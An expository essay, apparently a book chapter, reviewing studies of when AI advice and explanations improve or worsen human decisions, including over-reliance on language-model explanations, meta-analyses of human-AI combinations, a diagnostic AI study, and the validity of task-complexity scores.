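A language model's explanation can be quick to read and sound convincing whether or not the answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested how well such explanations help people check facts that an AI has extracted from articles about threatened animals. Each of the 162 participants judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. The researchers had a small language model, GPT-OSS 20B, write the wrong answers.

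One group checked the answers against the full article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third against an explanation from the same language model. The last two rows are estimates calculated from the published averages, using the fact that a correct judgment means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
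|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

The explanations were the quickest to use, but people who had them accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people who had the article. They also accepted nearly all the right answers, so overall accuracy differed little, and the differences weren't significant.

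Irons and colleagues excluded articles where a participant had opened the explanations for fewer than four of the five answers. Most of the people who accepted wrong answers had therefore opened the explanation and at least had the chance to read it, so skipping the check altogether can't explain the result.

They also had little chance of finding the mistake. The researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. Participants with explanations couldn't open the article to check for themselves. It was fairly reasonable for them to trust what looked like an independent check. People who could consult the source might do better.

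An exploratory analysis suggests that the harm was greater for complex answers. For short answers, such as where a study took place, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with explanations were less accurate than those with the full article (p = 0.02). Irons and colleagues suggest that people avoided the effort of checking these longer answers. Or people may have tried to check, but the explanation left out what they needed.

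Together, the experiments suggest that an explanation helps people catch wrong advice only if it makes the advice easier to check, or at least no harder, and contains something that looks different when the AI is wrong.

| Explanation | Easier than doing the task alone? | Can it reveal a mistake? | Effect on following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route, hard maze | much easier | yes | lower |
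| Written moves, hard maze | not much | yes, with work | no detectable change |
| Model's weights, unusual apartment | no | yes, for someone who spots the bathrooms | higher |
| Heatmap, noisy image | yes | rarely | no significant change |
| Highlighted words, easy biography | not much | yes, for someone who knows the answer | lower, on weak evidence |
| Highlighted words, hard biography | not much | rarely | no reduction |
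| Language model's explanation, extracted fact | much easier | rarely | higher |

The easy biographies are the exception, since highlighting seemed to help there without saving much effort. Anyone who fills in the third column after seeing the results can also make the theory fit. To avoid this, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes directly measuring how well a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers could then use that score to predict over-reliance in a new experiment.

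Links to sources are another way to let people check a language model's answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a study in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced over-reliance. Yet according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), few people in such studies inspect the evidence behind the links. For most users, the expected benefit of opening a source may not justify the effort.

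Researchers can also use sources to study the two routes separately. How often people open a source shows whether they chose to check, and how often those who open it reject a wrong answer shows whether checking worked. If complex questions mainly make people less likely to open sources, making checks easier or raising the stakes should help. If they mainly make people who open sources less likely to reject wrong answers, people need better evidence or more knowledge of the subject.

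## When AI help makes decisions better, and when it makes them worse

Someone who misses some of an AI's mistakes may still decide better with its advice than without it. Many people expect advice to help most on complex tasks, and the usual argument has three premises:

1. People do worse as tasks become more complex.
2. AI systems lose less accuracy than people do.
3. People use the advice they get.

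If all three hold, AI help should be worth more on complex tasks than on simple ones.

"Worth more" could mean an improvement on what the person would score alone or on what the AI would score alone. The loan officer in an earlier example could raise her score on 100 complex files from 60 to 80 by switching to the AI's answers, but on simple files she did best to ignore it. Compared with working alone, the advice was therefore worth 20 extra correct decisions on complex files and none on simple ones. But the AI would also have scored 80 on the complex files without her, so the two together did no better than the AI alone.

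*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines "human augmentation" as an improvement over the person alone, and "human-AI synergy", or complementarity, as an improvement over both the person and the AI. In the officer's complex files, there was a lot of augmentation but no synergy.

The premise about people has fairly good support. The trip planners and factory managers described earlier were less accurate on complex tasks. But the students who controlled a simulated system did just as well after it doubled in size, so the effect depends on what makes the task complex. The premises about AI and about the use of advice are harder to test, because many experimenters decide in advance how accurate the adviser will be.

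### Pairs of people planning trips

Salimzadeh and Gadiraju used a trip-planning task much like the one described earlier, but with 128 pairs of people. Each pair planned three trips, choosing from ten routes. Simple trips had four constraints and complex ones had eight. As before, half the participants had exact information and half had approximate information.

Each person first chose a route alone. The pair then compared choices in a chat, saw the AI's recommendation, talked again and agreed on a final route. The simulated AI was right on two of the three trips in every condition.

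| Average | 4 constraints | 8 constraints | Exact information | Approximate information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of individuals at first | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy of pairs at the end | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Gain | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Agreement with the AI | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

The gain was more than twice as large on complex trips, as the argument predicts. But pairs beat both the individual baseline and the AI only on simple trips. On complex trips, they scored about 5 points below the AI, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation.

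The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy, so the experiment can't support the premise that AI loses less accuracy than people as tasks get more complex. A real route planner might also have struggled with eight constraints.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the AI, because every pair used it and the final scores combine the effects of advice and discussion. Discussion alone could explain the scores. If two people's mistakes are unrelated, exactly one of them will be right on about 36% of simple trips and 50% of complex ones. A pair without AI would reach the published scores by settling those disagreements correctly 58% of the time on simple trips and 64% on complex ones.

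The individual version of the experiment weakly suggests that discussion did matter. People with a similar adviser but no partner scored 0.79 with four features and 0.58 with eight, each only 3 points above what individuals in the pairs study scored before any help. If the participants were comparable, advice helped about equally on simple and complex trips, and the rest of the gain on complex trips came from discussion. But the two experiments had different participants, and only the individual one paid a bonus for correct answers.

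The difference between the two gains is not very secure either. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju report it as statistically significant in a rank-based test (p = 0.017). But based on the published averages and standard deviations, with each pair counted once, the difference is about 1.4 standard errors, which would not normally be significant.

The premise that people use the advice held only partly, because pairs often chose a wrong route when the AI was right. The AI was right on exactly two of the three trips, so the accuracy and agreement figures imply that pairs chose a wrong route on those two between 24% and 40% of the time when trips were complex, and between 16% and 24% when trips were simple.

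Salimzadeh and Gadiraju's finding that pairs were more efficient on complex trips than on simple ones should be given no weight. They define efficiency as performance per minute and report 0.04 for complex trips and 0.03 for simple ones. But pairs were less accurate on complex trips and took almost exactly as long, 477 seconds against 483. Dividing average accuracy by average time gives about 0.08 a minute for complex trips and 0.10 for simple ones, which reverses the finding. Counting only the time after the recommendation also reverses it, giving 0.37 and 0.50. An average of ratios can differ from a ratio of averages, but probably not by this much.

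### Better than the person, or better than both

The same pattern appears in an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe. The experiment kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People found the reviews much harder. Here are the results for those two tasks beside those from the pairs study, where "together" also includes the effect of discussion.

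| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over people | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Trips, 4 constraints | 76% | 67% | 79% | +3 | +3 |
| Trips, 8 constraints | 55% | 67% | 62% | +7 | −5 |
| Trips, exact information | 87% | 67% | 91% | +4 | +4 |
| Trips, approximate information | 45% | 67% | 51% | +6 | −16 |

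In each of the three comparisons, people gained more on the version they found harder, and the combination did worse relative to the AI.

People can gain more from AI advice without using it more skilfully. Suppose a traveller uses no judgement and tosses a coin to choose between their own route and the AI's. Their expected accuracy is halfway between the two, so compared with working alone, it rises from 0.55 to 0.61 on complex trips and falls from 0.76 to 0.71 on simple ones. Real human-AI pairs beat the coin by about 8 points on simple trips but by only 1 on complex ones.

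Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, show the same split between the two kinds of gain. They measure each gain with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores and corrected for small samples. A g of 0.5 usually counts as medium-sized.

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on non-generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did the same for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. They excluded simulated advisers and simple classifiers, so their results don't depend on error rates that researchers invented.

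| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over people alone (g) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 95% interval | 0.53 to 0.74 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Gain over the better of the two (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% interval | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

On average, people decide and perform better with AI than without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. The intervals in the last row overlap, so they don't show that human-AI combinations have become worse with generative AI.

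The comparison with the better of the two is the less certain part of the newer analysis. It uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers tested the AI by itself, and the estimated effect shrinks to −0.20 without outlying experiments. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. A second AI system from a different family of models checked 30 papers at the extraction stage and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but the researchers call for larger independent checks.

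Neither analysis lists task complexity among the factors that mattered. In the 2024 analysis, it mattered whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54) but much better than people alone (g = 0.74). In the 2026 analysis, people again gained more from AI that was better than they were (p = 0.007).

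People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, which explains part of this. Someone who ignores the advice loses nothing if they are the better judge, but a lot if the AI is. But ignoring advice can't produce a gain of 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. The bird and hotel results fit that explanation, as does the fall from 8 points above the coin toss to 1 point above it.

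Complexity therefore matters indirectly. If extra cues make people less accurate but don't affect the AI, the AI can become more accurate than people on a task where people were better. People then have more to gain from advice, and people and the AI together are less likely to beat the AI alone. But if the extra cues reduce the AI's accuracy just as much, there is no reason to expect either change.

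### What is hard for people and what is hard for AI

Few studies compare people with a real AI system on both harder and easier cases. A recent one, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), reports results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act like a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis.

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was tested on 304 hard cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It diagnosed 83% of them correctly, according to 박 (2026) in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) describes the emergency cases as common presentations.

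Physicians who could look things up were 11 points less accurate on the hard cases than on the common ones, while the AI was 3 points more accurate. This supports the premise that AI loses less accuracy than people when cases are harder, at least for this system and these two sets of cases.

The simulation is weaker evidence about complexity because its two sets of cases came from different sources, and nobody counted the cues or steps in them. A generalist can miss a rare disease they have never seen, even if two test results are enough to identify it. The physicians were generalists, but cases like the journal's usually go to specialists or teams, who might have lost far less accuracy. As EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, the simulation also did not establish what would happen to patients.

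People and AI can have difficulty with different cases. A loan officer may lose track of how twelve figures affect one another, while a program can combine them without forgetting any. But the program may make a mistake on an application unlike the examples it was trained on, even when the officer can see the problem at once. The model described earlier that overpriced apartments with unusually many bathrooms made this kind of mistake.

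| | AI is usually right | AI is often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People are usually right | a routine application from a salaried teacher | an application with income entered in the wrong currency |
| People are often wrong | a file with twelve figures that affect one another | a new restaurant whose success nobody can predict |

AI advice improves people's decisions most on the file with twelve figures, while human review improves the AI's decisions most on the application with the wrong currency. Neither the advice nor the review helps much with the restaurant. A bank that sorts applications by how many cues they contain will put the twelve-figure file in the complex group, but the bank can't tell from that number which files the AI gets wrong.

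### Help that suits the task

AI can also be useful by saving work, whether or not it is more accurate than the person. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021), 201 people searched for housing in three sessions over a week. Only one of twelve homes met all the requirements, and a correct choice earned a bonus of £0.25. Easy searches had three requirements, such as a maximum rent, and complex ones had five. Participants could search by themselves or ask a simulated system, whose suggestion the researchers made right or wrong.

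Checking every home against every requirement takes up to 36 comparisons in the easy search and 60 in the complex one, while checking only the system's suggestion takes three or five. A correct suggestion can therefore save up to 33 comparisons in the easy search and 55 in the complex one, and it remains easy to verify. On a task like this, AI help should become more useful as complexity grows, provided people check the suggestion.

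However, Tolmeijer and colleagues designed the experiment to study how trust develops, not to test that. They found that first impressions mattered a great deal, and they don't mention an effect of complexity in their summary of the results. The trust scores could hardly have shown one, because everyone did one easy and one complex search per session and rated their trust only at the end. The complex search also had only two extra requirements, which is a small change.

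When people have to compare many things, the form of the help matters too. In the factory experiment by Figliè and colleagues, 134 managers did the energy, power-down and crew tasks with either a chatbot or a dashboard, both giving access to the same data.

The last column shows how much more mental workload managers reported with the dashboard than with the chatbot, measured in standard deviations of the random variation in their ratings.

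| Task (Wood score) | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Seconds, chatbot | Seconds, dashboard | Extra workload with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use (3) | 93% | 86% | 81 | 118 | 1.74 |
| Power-down (9) | 87% | 83% | 209 | 181 | 0.91 |
| Crews (31) | 47% | 50% | 380 | 339 | 0.78 |

On the simplest task, the energy task, the chatbot saved managers time and effort compared with the dashboard and seemed to improve accuracy. The accuracy advantage had disappeared by the most complex task, and the change between those two tasks was statistically significant (p = 0.029). The evidence for an accuracy advantage on any one task is mixed. In the main analysis, the advantage on the energy task was between 2 and 13 points, but Figliè and colleagues also cite a check that found no reliable difference in accuracy on any single task. The chatbot was clearly faster only on the energy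 task. Managers still found it less demanding than the dashboard on the crew task, although the difference had more than halved.

These results seem to contradict the idea that AI help is worth more on complex tasks, but everyone in the experiment had a tool, so it compared AI with a good alternative rather than with no help. The experiment also didn't test the chatbot alone, so it's unclear whether the chatbot gave poor answers on the crew task, or the managers asked poor questions or misused good answers.

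The scoring rule adds to the uncertainty. To rank machines for the maintenance crew, for example, the researchers weighted lost availability and downtime at 40% each, alarms at 15% and utilisation at 5%, but the managers' instructions listed the indicators to check but not their weights.

Figliè and colleagues explain their results with cognitive fit theory, which Vessey proposed in 1991 in an analysis of research on graphs and tables. The theory holds that people solve a problem by forming a mental representation of it, based on the question and how the information is displayed. They can work directly from a display that suits the question, but otherwise they first have to convert the information into another form, which takes effort and can introduce mistakes. For example, a line graph immediately shows whether an applicant's debt is rising, but a table is better for finding the exact debt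 in March.

By this reasoning, a dashboard suits comparisons better than a chat, where earlier answers scroll out of view. Figliè and colleagues had therefore predicted that the chatbot's advantage would shrink.

The theory did less well at predicting which tool would suit which task. Finding the day with the highest value is a visual comparison, which should have favoured the dashboard, but managers did it faster with the chatbot. The other two tasks were more analytical and should have favoured the chatbot's words and numbers, but it had no stable advantage. Figliè and colleagues suggest that on the easy task, the effort of learning the dashboard outweighed any benefit from its charts. For the harder tasks, they draw on a later extension of the theory, in which people fall back on visual comparison when analysis becomes too demanding. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers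 proposed them after seeing the results.

The fixed order of the tasks, from least to most complex, is a more serious problem. Figliè and colleagues chose it because later tasks required familiarity with the terms and tools from earlier ones, and changing the order would have mixed practice with complexity in another way. But a dashboard takes longer to learn than a chat window, so the chatbot's advantage could have shrunk because managers were getting used to the dashboard, even if complexity had no effect on the comparison.

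The timing of the change fits this explanation fairly well, since practice often helps most at the start. For both time and workload, nearly all of the change came between the energy and power-down tasks, and the step from the power-down task to the crew task made no significant difference. If complexity were responsible, most of the change should have come in the second step, where the Wood score rises by 22 points, compared with 6 in the first. Accuracy doesn't follow this pattern, since its gap narrowed by about 4 points and then by 7, but neither step was significant by itself.

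Researchers could separate the effects of practice from those of complexity by training everyone on their assigned tool until they stopped getting faster, then giving each person only one of the three tasks. They could also add a group that uses both tools. Managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's output alone than on the dashboard's, but they were more willing to rely on the chatbot if they could check it with another analytical tool. A chatbot that found the relevant figures and opened the right chart might keep the advantages of both, though switching between them could take extra effort.

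### When the AI is stronger on the hardest cases

If an AI outperforms people by the widest margin on the hardest cases, those are the cases where people gain most from its advice. They may also be the cases where a person has least to add. The most that human judgement can add to the AI's accuracy is:

largest possible gain over the AI = (1 − a) × q

Here a is the AI's accuracy, and q is how often the person would be right when the AI is wrong. If q is 0.5, a person who overrides the AI exactly when it is wrong and they are right could raise accuracy by 10 percentage points if the AI is right 80% of the time, but by only 2.5 points if it is right 95% of the time.

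The physicians in Microsoft's study worked without the AI, so we don't know how they would have done with it. We can still make a rough calculation if we assume their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, because q then equals their own accuracy.

| Share of cases | Common emergency cases | Hard published cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 38% | 30% |
| AI right, physician wrong | 42% | 53% |
| AI wrong, physician right | 9% | 6% |
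| Both wrong | 11% | 11% |

Physicians could raise the AI's accuracy by at most 9 percentage points on the common cases and 6 on the hard ones, and only if they recognised every case in which they were right and the AI was wrong, without overriding any correct diagnosis. In hard cases where only one of the two is right, the physician is right about one time in ten.

Even good judgement may then improve accuracy only slightly. Suppose a physician overrides the AI in 90% of the cases where she is right and it is wrong, and in only 10% of those where it is right and she is wrong. On common emergency cases, she corrects a mistake in 8.5% of cases and introduces one in 4.2%, adding about 4 points to the AI's accuracy. On hard cases, the figures are 5.5% and 5.3%, so her overrides add almost nothing. She is just as good at telling right advice from wrong, but there are fewer AI mistakes she could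 correct and more correct diagnoses she could wrongly override.

The calculation would change if q differed from the physicians' overall accuracy. If rare diseases confuse both physicians and AI, q is lower and the possible gain is even smaller. q is higher if the person knows something the AI doesn't, such as a loan officer who has heard that the applicant's employer closed that morning. Specialists would probably also have a higher q. With q at 0.7, the largest possible gain on the hard cases would be about 12 points instead of 6.

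A bank or hospital therefore can't assign staff based on complexity alone. Giving the most complex files to the most experienced people makes sense if those are the files the AI gets wrong. If the AI does best on those files, experienced staff may be more useful on simpler ones that it often gets wrong. To find out, the bank would have to record the AI's answer and an independent human answer for a sample of files at each level of complexity, then compare both with the outcome. It would know much less about the applicants it refused, because repayment records exist only for approved loans.

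The person and the AI can also handle separate parts of a decision. With a loan file, for example, the AI could combine the figures while the officer checks whether they are genuine. In most decision experiments, each makes the whole decision, and the person then chooses between the answers. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that experiments with some division of labour had larger gains, both over people alone (p = 0.005) and over the better of the person or the AI alone (p = 0.031). These comparisons were exploratory, with no correction for the number of factors tested, and the experiments may have differed in other ways. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance. Their average gain over the better of the two was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the approach works.

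Law, ethics or safety sometimes requires a person to make the final decision. The comparison with the AI alone then matters less than whether people decide better with its advice than without it. If an officer decides 60 complex files correctly without advice and 75 with it, 15 more applicants get the right outcome, even if the AI alone would have decided 80 correctly.

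## Can one number capture task complexity?

A bank that wants its most experienced officers to handle its most complex loan files would like a single score for each file. Researchers would like one too, so that they could compare an experiment on loans with one on medical scans. Any such score needs construct validity, which is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. For a complexity score, that means four things:

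- People who score the same task separately get the same result.
- The score agrees with other measures of complexity.
- It doesn't mainly measure something else, such as length or stakes.
- It predicts how well people perform, although nobody used their performance to calculate it.

A complexity score can be consistent from one person to the next and still fail the other tests. For example, everyone who counts the letters in a loan file will get the same number, but that number is a poor measure of how complex the decision is.

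### Would two people count the same cues?

Suppose a loan file shows that an applicant missed payments in March and June. One coder (a person who applies the scoring rules) counts a single cue, the number of missed payments. Another counts two, because a recent missed payment is a worse sign than an old one. Wood's definition doesn't determine which count is correct, because that depends on what the act of assessing credit history requires.

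Coders disagree more about relationships between facts. Salimzadeh and colleagues sometimes count every combination of features as a cue, so six figures could score 6 if counted separately or 63 if every combination counts. A coder has to decide whether a screen shows a relationship between two figures or merely shows them side by side.

Salimzadeh and colleagues settled their rules by discussion and reported no rate of agreement, so their paper doesn't show whether a newcomer using the written rules would reach the same scores. Testing that would require two people to score the same tasks separately. Even simple classifications can go wrong, as when the same paper gives the share of studies that used proxy tasks as 14% in its results and 25% in its discussion.

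In *Validation of the Measure of Case‐Discussion Complexity*, Soukup, Lajmi and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on a 26-item checklist for cases that come before tumour boards, meetings where specialists agree on a patient's treatment. Each item adds 1, 3 or 4 points. A malignant tumour adds 1, for example, and a rare type of tumour adds 4. The assessors trained for two days on the checklist and practised on recorded meetings. A second assessor then scored 112 of the 555 case discussions without seeing the first assessor's scores.

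Their total scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.849, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.70 is the usual minimum. Agreement on individual items varied. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93 for lifestyle risks but only 0.49 for whether the patient had more than one cancer, even though that seems like a factual question. Trained people using a fixed checklist can evidently score complexity consistently, but researchers can't assume they will.

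### How weights can reverse the order

Coders may agree on all the counts for two tasks and still disagree about which task is more complex. For example, task A might have ten cues and two dependencies between acts, while task B has six cues and five dependencies.

| | Component | Coordinative | Total with equal weights | Total with coordinative counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
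| Task B | 6 | 5 | 11 | 16 |

Task A scores 10 + 2w and task B scores 6 + 5w, where w is the weight on coordinative complexity. Task A is more complex with equal weights (w = 1), but task B is more complex if coordinative complexity counts double (w = 2). The order changes when w passes 4/3.

The choice of weights can reverse an experiment's conclusion. Suppose people switch to the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements on task A and 45% on task B. If equal weights rank A as more complex, a researcher who uses them will report that people rely on AI less as complexity rises. If doubling the coordinative score makes B the more complex task, a researcher who does so will report the opposite from the same data.

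When one task scores higher than another on both counts, no choice of positive weights can change their order. This is true of the three factory decisions that Figliè and colleagues scored at 3, 9 and 31. Different weights would still change the gaps between the scores. With equal weights, the scores would be 3, 8 and 25.

### Do scores from rival theories agree?

In *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models*, Abdalla Doleh, Toni Somers and Ratna Babu Chinnam tested whether complexity scores based on four theories correlate. They had language models write business scenarios at three levels of complexity and kept 4,238 of them. A program scored each scenario by the theories of Wood, Campbell, and Liu and Li, and by element interactivity, the extent to which a person has to consider pieces of information together. It then added the four scores.

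| Correlation | Campbell | Liu and Li | Element interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Campbell | | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Liu and Li | | | 0.31 |

The first three scores are clearly correlated, probably in part because of how the models wrote the scenarios. The instructions for each level set the number of analytical steps and pieces of data, along with other structural requirements, so complex scenarios had more of several things at once. Few scenarios would have scored high on one count and low on another, as tasks A and B do.

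This also limits what the researchers could learn about weights. The program adds the four scores equally, but those that vary more have more influence on the total. Liu and Li's score accounts for 48% of the variation in the total, Campbell's for 42%, Wood's for 8% and interactivity for 2%. When Doleh and colleagues tried other weightings, the scenarios stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98, so the choice of weights makes little difference to ranking scenarios like these. But weights matter most when the different kinds of complexity diverge, and here they mostly rose together.

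The result for element interactivity is odder than the table suggests. The program's original score was

raw score = 10 × share of elements a person must consider at once + 0.6 × depth of dependencies + 0.2 × number of dependencies

In the theory, more interactivity means more complexity, but the formula gave high scores to simple scenarios. Doleh and colleagues reversed the score by subtracting it from 10.2. They reasoned that higher interactivity should mean a greater mental load, and that the score should rise with that load.

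Reversing a score changes the sign of its correlations, so the positive correlations of about 0.30 must have been about −0.30 before the reversal. The reversal can also give a scenario with far less interaction the higher interactivity score, as two invented examples show. In the first, a person must consider 80% of the elements at once, and there are four dependencies with a depth of two. Its raw score of 8 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 10 becomes 0.2. In the second, the share is 20% and there are no dependencies, so its raw score of 2 becomes 8.2.

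The problem may come from measuring interacting elements as a share of all elements. A scenario with only two figures, which a person must compare, scores 100%, while a scenario with twelve figures, six of which interact, scores only 50%. If so, counting the interacting elements would be a better fix than reversing the score.

Doleh and colleagues argue that the weak link with interactivity reflects the data rather than a failure of measurement. They say interactivity varied little between scenarios, so it couldn't correlate strongly with the other scores. I don't think this follows.

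The size of the units doesn't affect a correlation. Wood's score also contributed little of the variation in the total, but it correlated at 0.64 and 0.83 with the other two scores.

The researchers also used factor analysis, which tests whether a few underlying quantities could explain a set of scores. An exploratory analysis, which looks for the pattern that best describes the data, found one dominant factor that accounted for 62.5% of the variation. Confirmatory models, which specify the pattern in advance, fitted poorly. The usual index of misfit is the RMSEA, where values below about 0.08 are acceptable. The model with one factor had an RMSEA of 0.321, and the model with a separate factor for interactivity had one of 0.579. The second model's estimates imply a correlation of about 0.80 between the Wood and Campbell scores, but the actual correlation is 0.64.

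Doleh and colleagues reply that the RMSEA is unreliable for models with so few scores, and they rely on the exploratory analysis instead. Four scores do make the test weak, but the RMSEA is most erratic in small samples, and this sample was large. An exploratory analysis also can't make up for a failed confirmatory one, because it doesn't test a prediction.

### Complexity or length?

The total score correlated at 0.91 with the scenario's word count. Doleh and colleagues had set 0.30 as the highest correlation at which they would treat the score as measuring something distinct from length.

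Complex scenarios were longer by design, so the researchers calculated a partial correlation that removes the differences between the three intended levels of complexity. It was still 0.86. Among scenarios that the models wrote as complex, the correlation was 0.88. Ranking the scenarios by word count would therefore give nearly the same order as the program does.

The researchers argue in defence that a task with more steps and more conflicts takes more words to describe. They also trace the problem mainly to Liu and Li's score, and present it as a limit on what the total can show. The first point is fair, and some correlation with length is not a flaw. But a loan officer's file can also be long because it repeats the applicant's address on every page. To separate length from complexity, researchers could describe the same loan decision in 100 words and in 400, keeping every cue and dependency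 the same, and check whether the score barely changes, as a valid score would.

Agreement between judges can't establish whether one number captures task complexity either. Doleh and colleagues had language models from five companies rate scenarios independently of the program that calculated the scores. On the 44 scenarios for which all five gave usable ratings, the intraclass correlation was 0.997, and kappa for the three levels was 0.971.

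Doleh and colleagues accept that agreement among their five language models shows consistency, not correctness. Five bank managers who judged applicants by their handwriting might agree just as well without measuring creditworthiness. The researchers chose models from different companies so that a bias within one family couldn't produce the agreement, but this doesn't rule out a bias that all five share. For example, the models may all treat long scenarios as complex because they learned from much of the same kind of text.

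The figure of 0.997 may also be too high. In a larger set of 220 scenarios, agreement fell as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.44. If the 44 scenarios with complete ratings were easier to judge than the rest, agreement on the rest would be lower.

A similar problem affects questionnaires for people. *How a first impression biases cognitive load assessments* measured complexity with four items from a five-item scale, leaving out the fifth because it covered how the task's complexity interacts with what a person already knows. The study also used problems about the days of the week, which everyone knows, so that differences in knowledge wouldn't be mistaken for differences in complexity.

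### Does the score predict performance?

Doleh and colleagues did not measure human performance. They leave error rates, decision times and ratings by human experts to future work. The corresponding author also has a commercial interest in an assessment platform that uses the method, which makes an independent test more valuable.

The scores did reflect the complexity level the models were instructed to write. Scenarios averaged 16.5 points at the simple level, 30.0 at the moderate level and 43.5 at the complex level, and the intended level explained 59% of the variation in scores. Some of this agreement was built in, because the instructions fixed the number of steps and pieces of data, which the program then used in its scores. The software also rejected any scenario that scored more than one level away from the intended one.

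The score works less well for classifying single scenarios. The cut-off for "complex" is 50, but the average scenario that a model wrote to be complex scores below this and counts as moderate. If the scores of these scenarios are roughly normally distributed, only about three in ten reach the cut-off.

A complexity score can predict how people perform without showing how much more complex one task is than another. In *A structured analysis and quantitative measurement of task complexity in human-computer interaction*, 32 people did computer tasks of different sizes while the researcher recorded their times, errors and ratings of workload and difficulty. A linear formula and a logarithmic one predicted the results about equally well. Yet going from 4 cues to 8 adds as much complexity as going from 8 to 12 in a linear formula, and as much as going from 8 to 16 in a logarithmic one.

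A score can also predict behaviour in one place but not in another. Soukup and colleagues compared the length of case discussions at an American hospital with earlier data from British tumour boards, using the same checklist.

| Complexity level | Average discussion, UK | Average discussion, US |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 min 13 s | 8 min 4 s |
| Moderate | 2 min 10 s | 8 min 1 s |
| High | 2 min 50 s | 8 min 31 s |
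| Very high | 4 min 32 s | 8 min 42 s |

In Britain, the most complex cases took almost four times as long as the least complex. In the American hospital, times didn't differ significantly between complexity levels, and the score explained about 2% of the variation in time, even though the assessors agreed well with one another.

The American boards chose which cases to discuss, and 74% of them were in the top level, compared with 23% in Britain. Only eight American discussions were in the lowest level, so there was little variation in which to detect a relationship. The American meetings also served to teach junior doctors, which may have lengthened discussion of even simple cases. Time is also only a rough measure of how well the doctors performed, because a long discussion isn't necessarily good or bad.

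Beckmann and Goode expected students to have more trouble controlling a simulated system with one extra link, but the students did slightly better. The researchers suggest that students could get close enough to the target while ignoring one of the dependencies, which would make the task no more complex than the original. This explanation is plausible, but they say it needs a test with different targets. Without that test, lowering the task's complexity score would mean basing it partly on the performance it was supposed to predict.

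### Three alternatives to a combined score

The simplest alternative is to keep Wood's three kinds of complexity separate, as Salimzadeh and colleagues do. Task A then has 10 cues and 2 dependencies, task B has 6 and 5, and no choice of weights can reverse a result. Experimenters can also estimate how much each kind matters for a given outcome. If each extra cue lowers accuracy by one percentage point and each extra dependency lowers it by three, but each adds ten seconds, then a dependency counts as much as three cues in predicting accuracy but only as much as one in predicting time. Task B is then more complex for accuracy (21 to 16) and task A for time (12 to 11), so no single total could rank the tasks correctly for both.

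With separate counts, some tasks can't be ranked at all, which is awkward for a bank that has to put its files in a queue. Experiments also need to be larger, because testing two levels of each kind of complexity in every combination takes eight groups of participants or sets of cases. Separate counts are no better than a total if coders disagree about what a cue is, or if the outcome depends on something Wood left out, such as uncertainty.

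Another option is to infer complexity from human performance. *A theoretical framework and quantitative architecture to assess team task complexity* (2005) uses a team's performance to judge how complex one task is compared with another. Errors and times reflect everything that makes a task hard, including features nobody thought to count, and nobody has to define a cue to use them.

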